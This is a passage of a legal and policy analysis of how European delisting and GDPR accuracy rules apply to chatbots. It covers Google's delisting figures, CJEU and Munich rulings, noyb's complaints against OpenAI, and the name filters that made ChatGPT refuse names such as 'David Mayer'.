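Much of this list resembles the criteria that the European Court of Human Rights uses for newspapers. Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius quote those criteria, which include prior conduct and the "content, form and consequences" of a publication. The CJEU cited that court's case law on old reports of criminal proceedings, which recognises a public interest in researching past events as well as in following the news.

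The CJEU then added that even when a request fails and the link stays, the search engine must order the results so that the overall picture matches the current legal position. If a court acquitted a man in 2018 of a charge from 2015, pages reporting the acquittal must come first. *Privacy and Search Engines*, a law article on the 2014 judgment, calls the choice between remembering and forgetting too crude and similarly proposes reordering results as a second remedy alongside delisting.

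*GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019), an article on the European Law Blog, points out that *GC and Others* did not settle which exception allows Google to process sensitive data in the first place. The CJEU referred to the exception for substantial public interest, but that exception requires a basis in EU or national law, and the court named none. Chatbot providers have the same problem, and may find it harder than Google to argue that the rules apply only after a request.

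### How often Google delists

Bertram and colleagues published Google's decisions by type of content for January 2016 to May 2019, leaving out misfiled URLs. The last column here multiplies the number of URLs by the delisting rate:

| Content of the page | URLs requested | Delisting rate | URLs delisted, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional information | 331,693 | 20.7% | 69,000 |
| No mention of the requester's name | 278,087 | 100% | 278,000 |
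| Miscellaneous | 226,681 | 70.4% | 160,000 |
| Written by the requester | 127,130 | 34.4% | 44,000 |
| Crime | 119,318 | 48.2% | 58,000 |
| Professional wrongdoing | 115,438 | 19.5% | 23,000 |
| Personal information, such as a home address | 106,996 | 96.8% | 104,000 |
| Political | 48,784 | 3.4% | 2,000 |
| Sensitive personal information | 34,530 | 92.6% | 32,000 |

The delisting rates mostly follow the criteria, since hardly anyone needs to find a stranger's home address, while voters need to find criticism of a politician. Sensitive information has a slightly lower rate than addresses and phone numbers because it appears more often in news articles, where there may be a public interest in it.

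The 48.2% delisting rate for crime covers acquittals and exonerations as well as convictions, so it doesn't mean that Google delists half of all pages about convictions. In one case, a judge acquitted someone of domestic violence because no medical report confirmed the victim's injuries, and Google delisted the news article about it. Professional wrongdoing also includes acquittals, but its delisting rate is much lower, presumably because clients and employers have more use for that information.

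Google delisted 77.2% of the URLs that minors submitted, compared with 46.5% for private individuals, 37.7% for public figures outside government and 13.2% for politicians and officials. These rates appear to count misfiled URLs as refusals, so they aren't directly comparable with the rates by content. They also depend on what each group asks Google to delist. The rate for politicians may be low partly because many of them ask Google to hide political content.

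The table shows how few grants required any weighing. The last column adds up to about 767,000 URLs before rounding, and 278,087 of those, or 36%, led to pages that never named the requester. Google delisted all of them because there was no public interest to weigh against the request. (The rates by requester imply about 856,000 grants, which would make the share about a third. Bertram and colleagues don't explain the difference.) Personal and sensitive information account for another 18%, and Google granted nearly all of those requests too.

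The public interest is disputed in the remaining five categories: professional information, the requester's own writing, crime, professional wrongdoing and politics. Google delisted only about 26% of the URLs in these categories, compared with 55% of all correctly filed URLs. A chatbot provider would get few requests like the 278,087 easy ones, because a complaint about an answer normally concerns something the chatbot wrote about the person. If the provider weighed the rest as Google does, it would probably refuse a larger share of its requests than Google does.

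Search users may approve of such refusals. Lloyd and Umbach (2025), in *Right to Be Delisted?*, ran a survey experiment with a representative sample of over 20,000 people in five countries. Participants read short descriptions of borderline cases in which the content was of public interest. They generally felt warmer towards a search engine that kept the information in its results than towards one that delisted it, though how much warmer depended on the details of the case. People in countries with a right to be forgotten knew more about it and were more likely to support delisting. *Right to be Delisted* (2025), the version of the abstract on Google's research website, adds that the law probably doesn't explain all of the difference between countries.

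Lloyd and Umbach conclude that experts who know the local context should review the requests. Their result probably doesn't extend to home addresses or medical records, because they chose cases with a public interest. People can also feel warmly towards a company without judging that it decided correctly, and they may feel differently about their own conviction than about a stranger's. Pew Research Center also found that people's views in the United States depended on the kind of information.

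### Two of Google's cases, decided again for a chatbot

In the first case, a flyer for a student fraternity's event contained prohibited nationalist lyrics, which led to legal proceedings against one student. The authorities later dropped the proceedings. The Austrian data protection authority asked Google to delist 12 URLs about the affair. Google agreed to delist them all because the person had been a student at the time and was not involved in politics.

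Suppose this person, now an accountant, asks a chatbot provider to suppress the same story. The main reasons for delisting still hold. The accountant has no public role, and the proceedings led to no conviction. The information also concerns a criminal matter and perhaps political opinions, so the strict test from *GC and Others* would apply. The chatbot should leave the affair out when someone asks who the accountant is.

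However, the request is harder to carry out. Google's reviewers could read all 12 pages, but a chatbot's answer has no fixed text, so the provider must decide about sentences that the model hasn't written yet. One answer might mention the proceedings but not that the authorities dropped them. Another might leave out the year, making a client think the affair is recent. A third might combine the affair with the accountant's present employer and home town from other sources. A newspaper article at least usually carries a date, and a reader can see that it is about a student.

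A user might also ask about the flyer without knowing the accountant's name. Delisting would give no protection, since a search for the fraternity and the event would still bring up articles that name the accountant. A chatbot can do better by describing the event and the proceedings without the name. The user learns nearly everything of public interest, and the accountant's clients don't come across the story. The decision may have to change if the accountant runs for parliament, because then voters would have a reason to ask about it.

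In the second case, a politician asked Google to delist 11 news articles and blog posts from 2012 about the politician's allegedly illegal professional practice. The pages also included information about the politician's sexual orientation, which the politician had made public in a book. Google refused to delist any of them because of the politician's current public role.

A chatbot provider can weigh the two facts separately, whereas Google could only keep or remove each page as a whole. The alleged misconduct should stay available, for the same reason as in search. An answer that mentions it should start with any later outcome, give the year and make clear that it was an allegation. This is how the duty to show the current legal position would apply to a written answer.

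Sexual orientation is sensitive data, but the politician's own book brings it within the exception for information a person has manifestly made public. The provider could therefore refuse to suppress it. Yet the voters' interest in the misconduct doesn't depend on the politician's orientation, and a chatbot can reveal it to people who never asked. Someone looking up the politician's voting record in a search engine would have to open one of the 2012 articles to learn about it, whereas a chatbot might mention it in the second sentence of a short biography.

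The provider could sensibly grant part of the request. The chatbot would leave the politician's orientation out of answers to general questions and questions about the misconduct, but could mention it when a user asks about the book. If the politician campaigns on gay rights and often speaks from personal experience, even answers to general questions could include it, and leaving it out might look as if the provider thought it shameful.

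A person's young age would also matter as much for a chatbot as for a search engine. The young survivor of the terrorist attack has as strong a claim against a chatbot as against Google, and the chatbot can describe the attack without naming the survivor.

### Whether chatbots need a stricter test

A stricter test would require a chatbot provider to show a greater public interest in keeping a statement than a search engine must show in keeping a link. Supporters can cite the CJEU's concern about the "structured overview" that a search on a name produces. The Working Party thought that delisting should not normally apply to a newspaper's own search function, because it covers only that site and doesn't produce a complete profile. By that reasoning, a system intrudes more on privacy the more complete the profile it assembles, and a chatbot can write a biography from facts that a search engine's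 user would have to gather from separate pages.

But the existing test already accounts for how serious the intrusion is. A reviewer can give more weight to a detailed profile and less to an answer that only gives someone's job title. A stricter rule for all answers would ignore the fact that some reveal less than the first page of search results would.

Another argument for strictness is that a chatbot produces text itself, so its provider has a weaker claim to the leniency that search engines enjoy. In *GC and Others*, the CJEU limited a search engine's duties because it links to pages that others publish. The EDPB writes that search engines "do not produce or present information" when explaining why laws rarely oblige them to publish anything.

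This argument can also support the opposite conclusion. If a chatbot resembles a publisher, its provider might claim the stronger freedom of expression that publishers have. That claim seems weak for an automatically generated biography, which no journalist researched and no editor approved. Users have a stronger claim. Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that freedom of expression in Europe includes the right to receive information. People who ask a chatbot about a minister have as much interest in the answer as people who use a search engine.

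Carnegy Arbuthnott (2023) argues on philosophical grounds that appeals to privacy fail for information that is legitimately on the public record. When somebody digs up outdated facts about them, people can instead object to distortion, which harms their interest in how they present themselves to others. Chatbots are prone to distortion when they omit a date or summarize a life in three sentences, but more context would often correct it. If an answer states that a conviction dates from 1998 and describes what the person has done since, there is less reason to suppress the conviction. The objection to distortion therefore supports stricter rules on how a chatbot presents old facts, but only sometimes on whether it may mention them.

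One reason to use the same test for search engines and language models is that the two services overlap. Search engines now often show a generated answer above their links. If the tests differed, a company might have to remove a sentence from that answer but keep a link to the same information just below it. The public would lose a convenient answer, and the requester would gain little protection from anyone willing to click. The Working Party also wrote that the 2014 ruling could apply to other intermediaries whenever its conditions are met, and it did not suggest a different test for them.

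Some would even make it harder to win a request against a chatbot, since delisting decisions usually favor privacy partly because delisting takes so little away. The Working Party expected the effect on freedom of expression to be "very limited", since the page stays online and other search terms still find it. Users lose more if a chatbot provider suppresses a fact in every answer, including answers about the event itself, so the provider would need a stronger reason to grant the request. This objection is much weaker if the provider suppresses the fact only in answers to questions about the person, just as delisting affects only searches for the person's name, and leaves it available in answers about the event.

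The same criteria seem good enough for search engines and chatbots, provided that reviewers treat how an answer presents a fact as part of the intrusion. A stricter test for chatbots would also change fewer decisions than the debate suggests. Google already delists nearly all home addresses and medical details, *GC and Others* already requires strict necessity for sensitive and criminal data, and criticism of a serving politician would probably stay available under either test. The main difference would be in professional information, the largest category in Google's figures. Google delists about a fifth of it, but a chatbot can do harm that a web page showing its date usually doesn't, for example by describing someone as the director of a company they left ten years ago.

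## When the statement about the person is false

Most delisting disputes concern true information that somebody would prefer others not to find. A chatbot can also invent claims about a person that appear on no web page. European law has a rule for false content in search results, but the CJEU made it for pages that somebody else wrote, so it only partly fits a company whose own system produced the falsehood.

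### The rule for false search results

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) laid down this rule in *TU and RE v Google*, case C-460/20. Two managers of a group of investment companies asked Google to delist articles that criticised the group's investment model, and to stop showing thumbnails, the small preview photos in an image search, taken from one of the articles. Napoli writes in *Diritto alla deindicizzazione e notizie false*, a commentary on the judgment, that the photos showed the managers among helicopters, aeroplanes and luxury cars. The managers called the articles inaccurate, but Napoli notes that they offered no evidence. Google refused because the articles concerned the managers' professional lives and it did not know whether the articles were accurate.

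Two courts in Cologne sided with Google. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then suggested that people who could reasonably sue the publisher should do so first and obtain at least a provisional ruling on the facts. The CJEU rejected this as an unreasonable burden. When requesting delisting, a person must show that the information is manifestly inaccurate, but they need only provide evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and they do not need a court ruling.

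The search engine must consider this evidence, but it does not have to look for missing facts or ask the publisher to respond. The judges worried that a search engine with a duty to investigate might delist pages almost automatically to avoid the work, making accurate reports of public importance hard to find.

To count as manifest, an inaccuracy has to be obvious from the evidence in the request, though the CJEU didn't list what qualifies. Suppose a page claims that Ana Ruiz, the architect from the earlier example, went to prison in 2010. If she sends an official certificate showing no convictions, a reviewer can decide on that basis. If the page claims that she misled a client, and she sends only her own account of their conversations, the reviewer can't tell who is right.

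The false part must also be more than a minor part of the whole page. An otherwise accurate report of a fraud trial can stay even if it gets the defendant's age wrong. The rule covers only facts, since nobody can prove an opinion true or false.

If there is good enough evidence that the statement is false, the search engine must delist the page without the usual weighing. The Court of Justice of the European Union holds that the rights to inform and to be informed do not cover false information of this kind. If the evidence falls short and no court has ruled against the publisher, the search engine may refuse, and the requester can then go to a data protection authority or a court. Once the search engine knows of such proceedings, it must add a warning about them to the search results. The Court's press release on the case, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-460/20* (2022), also stresses this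 requirement.

Napoli welcomes the judgment but objects that it gives the search engine a very broad first decision about truth and free expression. The same objection applies to letting chatbot providers decide, although they at least decide about text their own systems generated.

The CJEU's thumbnail ruling may matter for chatbots too. The court held that a search engine must judge a thumbnail by the photo and any text shown directly with it, without the article it came from, because people who see the thumbnail don't see the article. A chatbot's sentence also reaches the user apart from its source. By the same reasoning, a provider could not excuse a misleading sentence by pointing out that the linked page contains the full account.

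### Two complaints against OpenAI

On 29 April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Noyb did not name him, but Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reported that noyb's founder, Max Schrems, had confirmed he was the complainant. Schrems had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from producing the wrong date, and OpenAI had told him this was impossible.

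OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but could not correct the date, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, an article on the later complaint. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) quotes the company as saying that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research". OpenAI also did not disclose where the wrong date came from. It sent Schrems a further reply about his data in June 2024, but noyb considered the reply incomplete.

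The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record. He asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, whose bodies were found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It also said that he had tried to kill a third son and was serving the maximum sentence of 21 years. Holmen does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap in the invented story was close to the real one. These details make the story more believable to anyone who knows him. When Holmen complained, OpenAI sent him a template answer. noyb (2025) then filed a complaint with the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model (train it a little further) so that it would give accurate results about Holmen. noyb also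 suggested a fine.

Both complaints rely on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. noyb argues that OpenAI failed to take such steps in Holmen's case. It also quotes OpenAI's warning that its output may not accurately reflect real people, and treats this as an admission that the model cannot comply with the principle.

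That last argument goes too far. A duty to take reasonable steps does not require a guarantee that every sentence is true, and a newspaper can admit that it sometimes makes mistakes without admitting that it broke the law. Under Article 5(1)(d), inaccuracy is judged with regard to the purpose of the processing. OpenAI could argue that a language model's purpose is to produce likely text, but this doesn't help it much, because people ask ChatGPT who someone is in order to find out. The dispute is probably about which steps are reasonable once a person has reported a specific error, and doing nothing about an invented murder can hardly be reasonable.

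By the time noyb filed the complaint, OpenAI had given ChatGPT web search, and the chatbot no longer repeated the murder story. heise online reports that noyb attributes the change to the searches and suspects that the data behind the false story remain in the training material. Such data may not exist, because a model can invent a story from common patterns in crime reports. But if the story came from the weights, it could return whenever ChatGPT answers without searching.

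Both complaints have moved to Ireland's data protection authority, and neither had led to a decision when noyb last updated its public case logs. The log of the Schrems case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (noyb, 2024), listed the complaint as pending 19 months after filing, and the log of the Holmen case (noyb, 2025) listed that complaint as pending after ten months.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

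On 28 May 2026, the regional court in Munich ruled on invented statements in AI Overviews, the generated answers that Google shows above its search links (LG München I, 2026). The claimants were a publishing house with twelve imprints and its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes books and magazines about technology and history.

In January 2026, when someone typed the publishing house's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview for that search opened with "Yes", described dubious business practices, listed the marks of the alleged scam and advised customers on what to do. It associated the publishers with other, disreputable companies. The first source it listed, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, did not mention the publishers.

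The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February the search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews instead told readers not to confuse the publisher with the disreputable company.

The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements. They summarised and evaluated the search results in new wording and under new headings, and they made connections that none of the linked pages contained. The court held Google responsible for them because it had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms.

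Google wanted the more lenient treatment that German courts give to ordinary search results. For those results, a search engine has to act only once somebody points out an obvious violation, because it cannot check other people's pages and the web would be unusable without search. The judges found that neither reason applies to an overview. Google can compare the overview with its sources without contacting anyone, and people can search without it. The judges did not decide whether Google has to check an overview only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained.

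The judges also reasoned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a harmful fabrication that takes some work to disprove. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false statement.

The rules of proof were also much more favorable to the publishers than those in *TU and RE*. German law requires whoever makes a factual claim that seriously damages a reputation to show that it is true. Google submitted bad customer reviews, but the court did not accept remarks by unknown reviewers as proof. A sworn statement from the publishers' side was enough to show that the alleged link with the disreputable companies did not exist. The publishers lost on two claims. The first was that they worked with a debt collection company. The court did not consider this damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers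 had not shown it to be false. The second was that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, but neither overview contained that claim.

Freedom of expression also gave Google little protection. Some of the overview's sentences counted as opinions, which German law protects even when they are harsh. But the judges gave these opinions less weight because they came from an algorithm rather than anyone's conviction, and because they rested on false factual claims.

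The publishers in this case relied on a German right that protects the reputation of companies, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. Holmen could invoke the corresponding right of individuals in a German court. The judges considered both rights when they wrote about the gap in protection, so their reasoning would probably also apply to a false statement about a person.

The court's reasoning applies less clearly to a chatbot that answers without searching the web. Such an answer is even more clearly the provider's own, because it isn't based on linked pages. But the court also relied on Google's ability to compare the overview with its sources, and an answer generated from the model's weights has no sources to check it against. After a complaint, the provider could search for a source and treat a serious accusation as unfounded if it finds none.

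The ruling may not last, because it is a preliminary injunction from a lower court and Google announced that it would appeal, as Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that if a higher court upholds the ruling, Google could switch off AI Overviews in Germany and still have a search engine, whereas a chatbot company that did the same would have hardly any service left. This seems to be a stronger reason for limiting what a provider must do before anyone complains than for letting it ignore a complaint.

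Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark case. AI Overviews had named cheaper imitations of a company's branded perfumes and linked to the sellers. The court found that Google was not using the trademarks in its own commercial communication, because users would see the text as a form of search result. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the two judgments in *KI Flash* (2026) and considers them compatible, because the Berlin texts mostly stayed within what the search results contained and had a supporting link for each statement, while the Munich overviews went well beyond their sources. Trademark law also applies a different test from the law on reputation, so the Berlin judgment gives Google only limited support.

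### Whether a warning is enough

Google argued in Munich that users can check an overview by following its links, and that they know not to trust AI text blindly. The court answered that a false statement doesn't become lawful because further research could expose it. German courts already apply this to newspaper headlines. Because many people read only the front page, a headline that makes a complete statement must be acceptable on its own. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every link themselves.

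They also observed that the overview contained no sign that it might be unreliable. OpenAI might be able to distinguish its case on this point, because it tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. noyb replies that a disclaimer cannot remove a legal duty of accuracy.

An American court gave such warnings much more weight. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued in Georgia because ChatGPT had told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the host of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. The lawsuit was real but had nothing to do with him. The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the document he asked about, OpenAI had warned users of errors, and he soon found out that the accusation was false. She also found that the host had failed to show that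 OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The radio host sought damages for a past statement that one sceptical reader had seen, and American law required him to prove fault. The publishers sought an injunction to prevent future statements to anyone who searched for their name, and German law does not require fault for this kind of injunction. A person who asks a provider to stop a false statement is closer to the publishers' position.

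Under the GDPR, a warning should count for even less, because Article 5(1)(d) requires the controller to erase or correct inaccurate data, and a warning does neither. It may reduce the harm by making readers more careful, but a general warning doesn't tell them which sentence is wrong. Someone who reads that Holmen comes from Trondheim, has sons and murdered two of them has no more reason to doubt the false murder claim than the rest.

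### Are false statements easier to suppress?

A request to suppress a false statement ought to be easier to grant than one about an old but genuine conviction, because nobody has a legitimate interest in reading the false claim that Holmen killed his children. *TU and RE* supports this, and the argument is stronger when a chatbot invented the statement, because suppressing it silences no journalist or author. Once everybody agrees that a statement is false, there are no competing interests to weigh. The difficulties are reaching that agreement and deciding what the provider must do afterwards.

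#### Proof

Some false statements are easy to disprove. Schrems could prove his date of birth with the identity document that OpenAI's form already requires, and Holmen could send a certificate from the criminal records office. It is much harder to disprove that a company ignores letters from its customers, one of the claims in the Munich case.

People also deny things that are true, as the businessman with the forged acquittal papers did. If a provider suppressed every statement that somebody called false, a politician could have true statements about a scandal suppressed by calling them hallucinations, the usual word for things a chatbot makes up.

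A provider could reasonably start by looking for a source. If a reliable page supports the statement, the requester should have to show that it is manifestly inaccurate, as they must for search delisting. If the provider finds nothing, it should suppress the statement without asking the requester for more. This rule would sometimes hide a true accusation that appears only in a book or an archive the provider can't search. But the provider could restore the statement when someone supplies the source, and until then the loss to the public would usually be smaller than the harm from an invented crime.

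#### Rewording

The Munich injunction lists eight claims about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary, as they appeared in the two overviews. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. But if the next overview included a claim that the publishers evaded taxes, no item on the list would cover it.

Chatbots make this worse because the same confusion can produce many different falsehoods. heise online recalls a longtime court reporter whom ChatGPT described as a criminal because it mixed him up with the cases he had covered. Such a reporter may have covered hundreds of trials, so if the provider blocked the statement that he had committed a particular fraud, the chatbot might still accuse him of a burglary. The request would have to target the confusion itself, for example by asking the provider to stop the chatbot from attributing any crime to him unless a source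 names him as the offender.

#### Recurrence

Google told the Munich court that the disputed text had disappeared and that there was no longer any risk of repetition. The judges disagreed because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the same claims again.

A provider can test for this by asking the question many times, but rare falsehoods are easy to miss. Suppose a chatbot includes a falsehood in 1% of its answers, each independent of the others. The chance that twenty test answers all omit it is about 82% (0.99²⁰). The provider would need about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and that covers only one wording of the question. It would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model. A search engine avoids this problem with a delisted link because it can check the address each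 time before it shows the results.

#### Silence and correction

Suppressing a false statement does not supply the true one. In Schrems's case, the model gave a wrong date of birth, and blocking prompts about his date of birth would leave users without the right one. Correction is the better remedy for a public figure, whose date of birth people have ordinary reasons to look up. A chatbot with web search can often give the correct date by taking it from a reliable page.

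Holmen's case is different because strangers have no particular need for an answer about him. The chatbot can write that it has no reliable information on anyone of that name. A refusal that appears only for his name would be worse, since users might wonder what he had done. Holmen himself fears people will assume that a false claim about him has some truth to it.

An explicit denial could also hurt Holmen. If ChatGPT told users that he did not murder his sons, people who had never heard the accusation would learn of it. The changed Google overview was more defensible because anyone who searched for the publisher's name with "scam" had already raised the suspicion. On a search for the name alone, the same sentence would probably have done more harm than good. The warning about pending proceedings that the CJEU requires in search helps readers of a published article, but a chatbot would have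 to repeat the false claim it invented in order to mark it as disputed.

Suppression also doesn't reach anyone who has already read the statement. Holmen's original conversation was still available after ChatGPT had stopped producing the story. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to restrict OpenAI's processing of his data while the case was pending and to make OpenAI notify everyone who had received the output. Unlike a newspaper, a provider that stores conversations might be able to find those people, but it would have to search its users' private chats for Holmen's name.

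## Blocking a name or a fact in a model's output

OpenAI told Schrems that it could block certain prompts about him but could not correct his date of birth. Blocking is easier because the provider can leave the model unchanged and control only what goes in or what reaches the user. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on unlearning, calls this suppression and describes it as more pragmatic than removal. Suppression can act on the input, on the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) or on its logits (the scores it gives to every possible next word).

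Blocking single words through the logits can backfire. A model turns the score *l*(*w*) of each word *w* into a probability:

*p*(*w*) = exp(*l*(*w*)) / Σ exp(*l*(*v*)),

where the sum runs over all the words *v* that could come next. Suppose a model has written "Ana Ruiz lost her house in 1998 because of a", and only three words can follow. With invented scores, the probabilities are:

| Next word | Score | Probability | Probability with "debt" blocked |
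|---|---|---|---|
| debt | 4 | 84.4% | 0% |
| fire | 2 | 11.4% | 73.1% |
| flood | 1 | 4.2% | 26.9% |

To suppress the true statement that Ana Ruiz lost her house because of debt, the provider blocks the word "debt" by setting its score to minus infinity. The model now most likely writes that she lost it because of a fire, which is false. Acting on whole questions, answers or pages is usually safer than blocking single words.

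### A filter on a name

A name filter compares text with a list of names. The provider can run it on the user's question, the model's answer, or both. When a listed name appears, the filter stops the exchange and the user sees an error or a refusal.

A filter that checks only questions misses many cases where a person's name appears only in the answer. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) opens with a possible example. A clickbait website quoted Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, on whether an AI-generated Hagrid could replace the actor Robbie Coltrane in future Harry Potter films, and called him a professor at Cambridge. He had never spoken to the site. Binns and Edwards assume, without proof, that a language model invented the quotation. If so, whoever prompted the model probably asked about Hagrid and never typed Binns's name, so only a filter on the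 answer could have caught it.

Even when applied to a model's answers, a filter that looks for an exact full name misses "Ms Ruiz" and "A. Ruiz". More complex filters can recognise other ways of referring to a person, but Binns and Edwards expect these also to block both too much and too little. Determined people can often get round a filter.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

The best-known name filter was discovered in late November 2024, when users noticed that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". It replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat, so people had to open a new window to continue. *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reports that one user changed their name to David Mayer in the settings and asked ChatGPT to recite their account details, but this also failed. The name worked normally on the major search engines and rival chatbots.

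Within days, users and journalists had found five more names that had the same effect:

| Name | Who it probably refers to | Known dispute with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| David Mayer | Unclear, since many people have this name | None |
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | Complained publicly about an invented sexual harassment claim, but did not sue |
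| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert | Wrote about using the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None |
| David Faber | American television presenter | None |

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which developers use to build its models into their own programs. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, also notes that the problem affected only the consumer apps. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the chat ended whenever a prompt contained one of the names, even in the middle of a conversation. It also ended when a user wrote "David Mayer" backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. That prompt didn't contain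 the name spelled normally, so the filter must have been checking answers too.

#### What OpenAI confirmed

According to Ars Technica, OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged the name "David Mayer" and kept it out of responses. OpenAI had lifted the block by 3 December. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, adds that the tool had flagged the name for privacy protection. A spokesman said that OpenAI did not comment on individual cases, but that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy.

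OpenAI confirmed that it had a tool for flagging names and that it had flagged this one by mistake. It did not explain the other five names or say whether anyone had asked for a block.

#### What others guessed

The usual explanation is that OpenAI blocked the names of people who had complained. Ars Technica's reporter first ran into the block on Hood's name in mid-2023, but he dates it to April of that year, when, he says, OpenAI settled the dispute by agreeing to filter out the false statements. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* dismisses his explanation as the same speculation others had offered. The reporter defended it in a comment under the article, but he infers the April date from the timing of the dispute, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. Binns and Edwards give a different account of the dispute, in which Hood sued and apparently dropped the case in February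 2024.

Complaints could explain the blocks on Hood and Turley, and Techdirt suspects that Scorza's resulted from his deletion request. But Zittrain said publicly that he had never asked for a block, and nobody seems to know why Faber was on the list. Complaining also did not always lead to a block. When Ars Technica tried "Mark Walters", the radio host who sued OpenAI in Georgia, ChatGPT wrote about him without difficulty. Journalists also tested whether the blocks were related to the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, which cites work by both Turley and Zittrain, but the names of other writers cited there caused no errors.

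Many users suspected that "David Mayer" referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family, and the mystery fed conspiracy theories about the Rothschilds. There is no evidence for this. Others thought of a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used the historian's name as an alias, and in his last years the historian had payments blocked and travel plans thwarted. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to the error.

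Some people asked ChatGPT itself and got reasons such as privacy concerns and incomplete data. These answers aren't evidence either, because the filter was a separate program, and a model has no information about such a program unless the provider supplies it.

An earlier case fits the complaint theory better. In 2023 ChatGPT was generating claims that the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff was dead, and he asked OpenAI to erase his data. According to Binns and Edwards, Hanff reported that OpenAI responded by filtering his name. He considered this inadequate and demanded that the company delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which it evidently did not do.

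#### How long the blocks lasted

Cuthbertson reported in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* (2024) that the other five names still caused errors on 4 December 2024. On 25 April 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, reported that ChatGPT still failed on "Who is Jonathan Turley?" every time its researchers asked. The group saw this as political bias, but Turley did not believe OpenAI was retaliating against him.

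There seems to be no later public test, so it is unclear whether any of the blocks remain in December 2026. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since the last one, but changing the model doesn't automatically remove a block imposed by a separate filter.

#### What the blocks cost

In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) writes that OpenAI never contacted him and that the choice for the blocked people was "gangster or a ghost". He asks whether people should have a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten, and notes that no American precedent supports one. Zittrain, who has lectured on the right to be forgotten, found that ChatGPT failed even when his name was only the answer to a question. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard institute he directs, quotes him comparing the failure to the "blue screen of death" that Windows shows when it crashes.

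Blocking names also caused problems for other users. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. It also points out that anybody could stop ChatGPT from processing a web page by adding a blocked name to it.

Delisting is far more precise than OpenAI's filter. If Turley won a request against one article, Google would hide that article in searches for his name but still show his columns, his books and pages about other people called Jonathan Turley. OpenAI's filter suppressed every statement containing the name, including true ones that Turley wanted people to read. It also applied only to ChatGPT. The Washington Post had found in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, repeated the false harassment claim, and the filter did not affect Bing.

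### A filter on a name and a topic

A provider can narrow the block by stopping an answer only if it contains both a listed name and a listed topic. To detect the topic, the filter can look for words such as "auction" and "debt", or use a small classifier (a model trained to sort texts into categories). If both are present, the provider can refuse to answer or have the model write a new answer without the disputed fact. If a chatbot describes a mayor's career but refuses to answer a question about bribery, the user will suspect that the mayor has been linked to bribery.

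A topic can be too broad to block, as Hood's case shows. Blocking "Brian Hood" together with "bribery" would suppress ChatGPT's false accusation of bribery, but also the fact that he was a whistleblower who helped expose a bribery scandal. Blocking his name together with "prison" would be better, although it would still stop an answer explaining that he was never imprisoned.

Namesakes cause similar problems. Binns and Edwards mention a technology expert named Jeffrey Battle, whom an AI system confused with a convicted terrorist of the same name. A filter that blocks answers containing both "Battle" and "terrorism" would protect the expert but also suppress accurate answers about the convict.

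The filter also needs to read the question and the answer together. If someone asks who Ana Ruiz of Girona is and the chatbot replies, "She lost a house at auction in 1998", the answer contains the topic but not her name. In a longer conversation, the name may have come up ten messages earlier.

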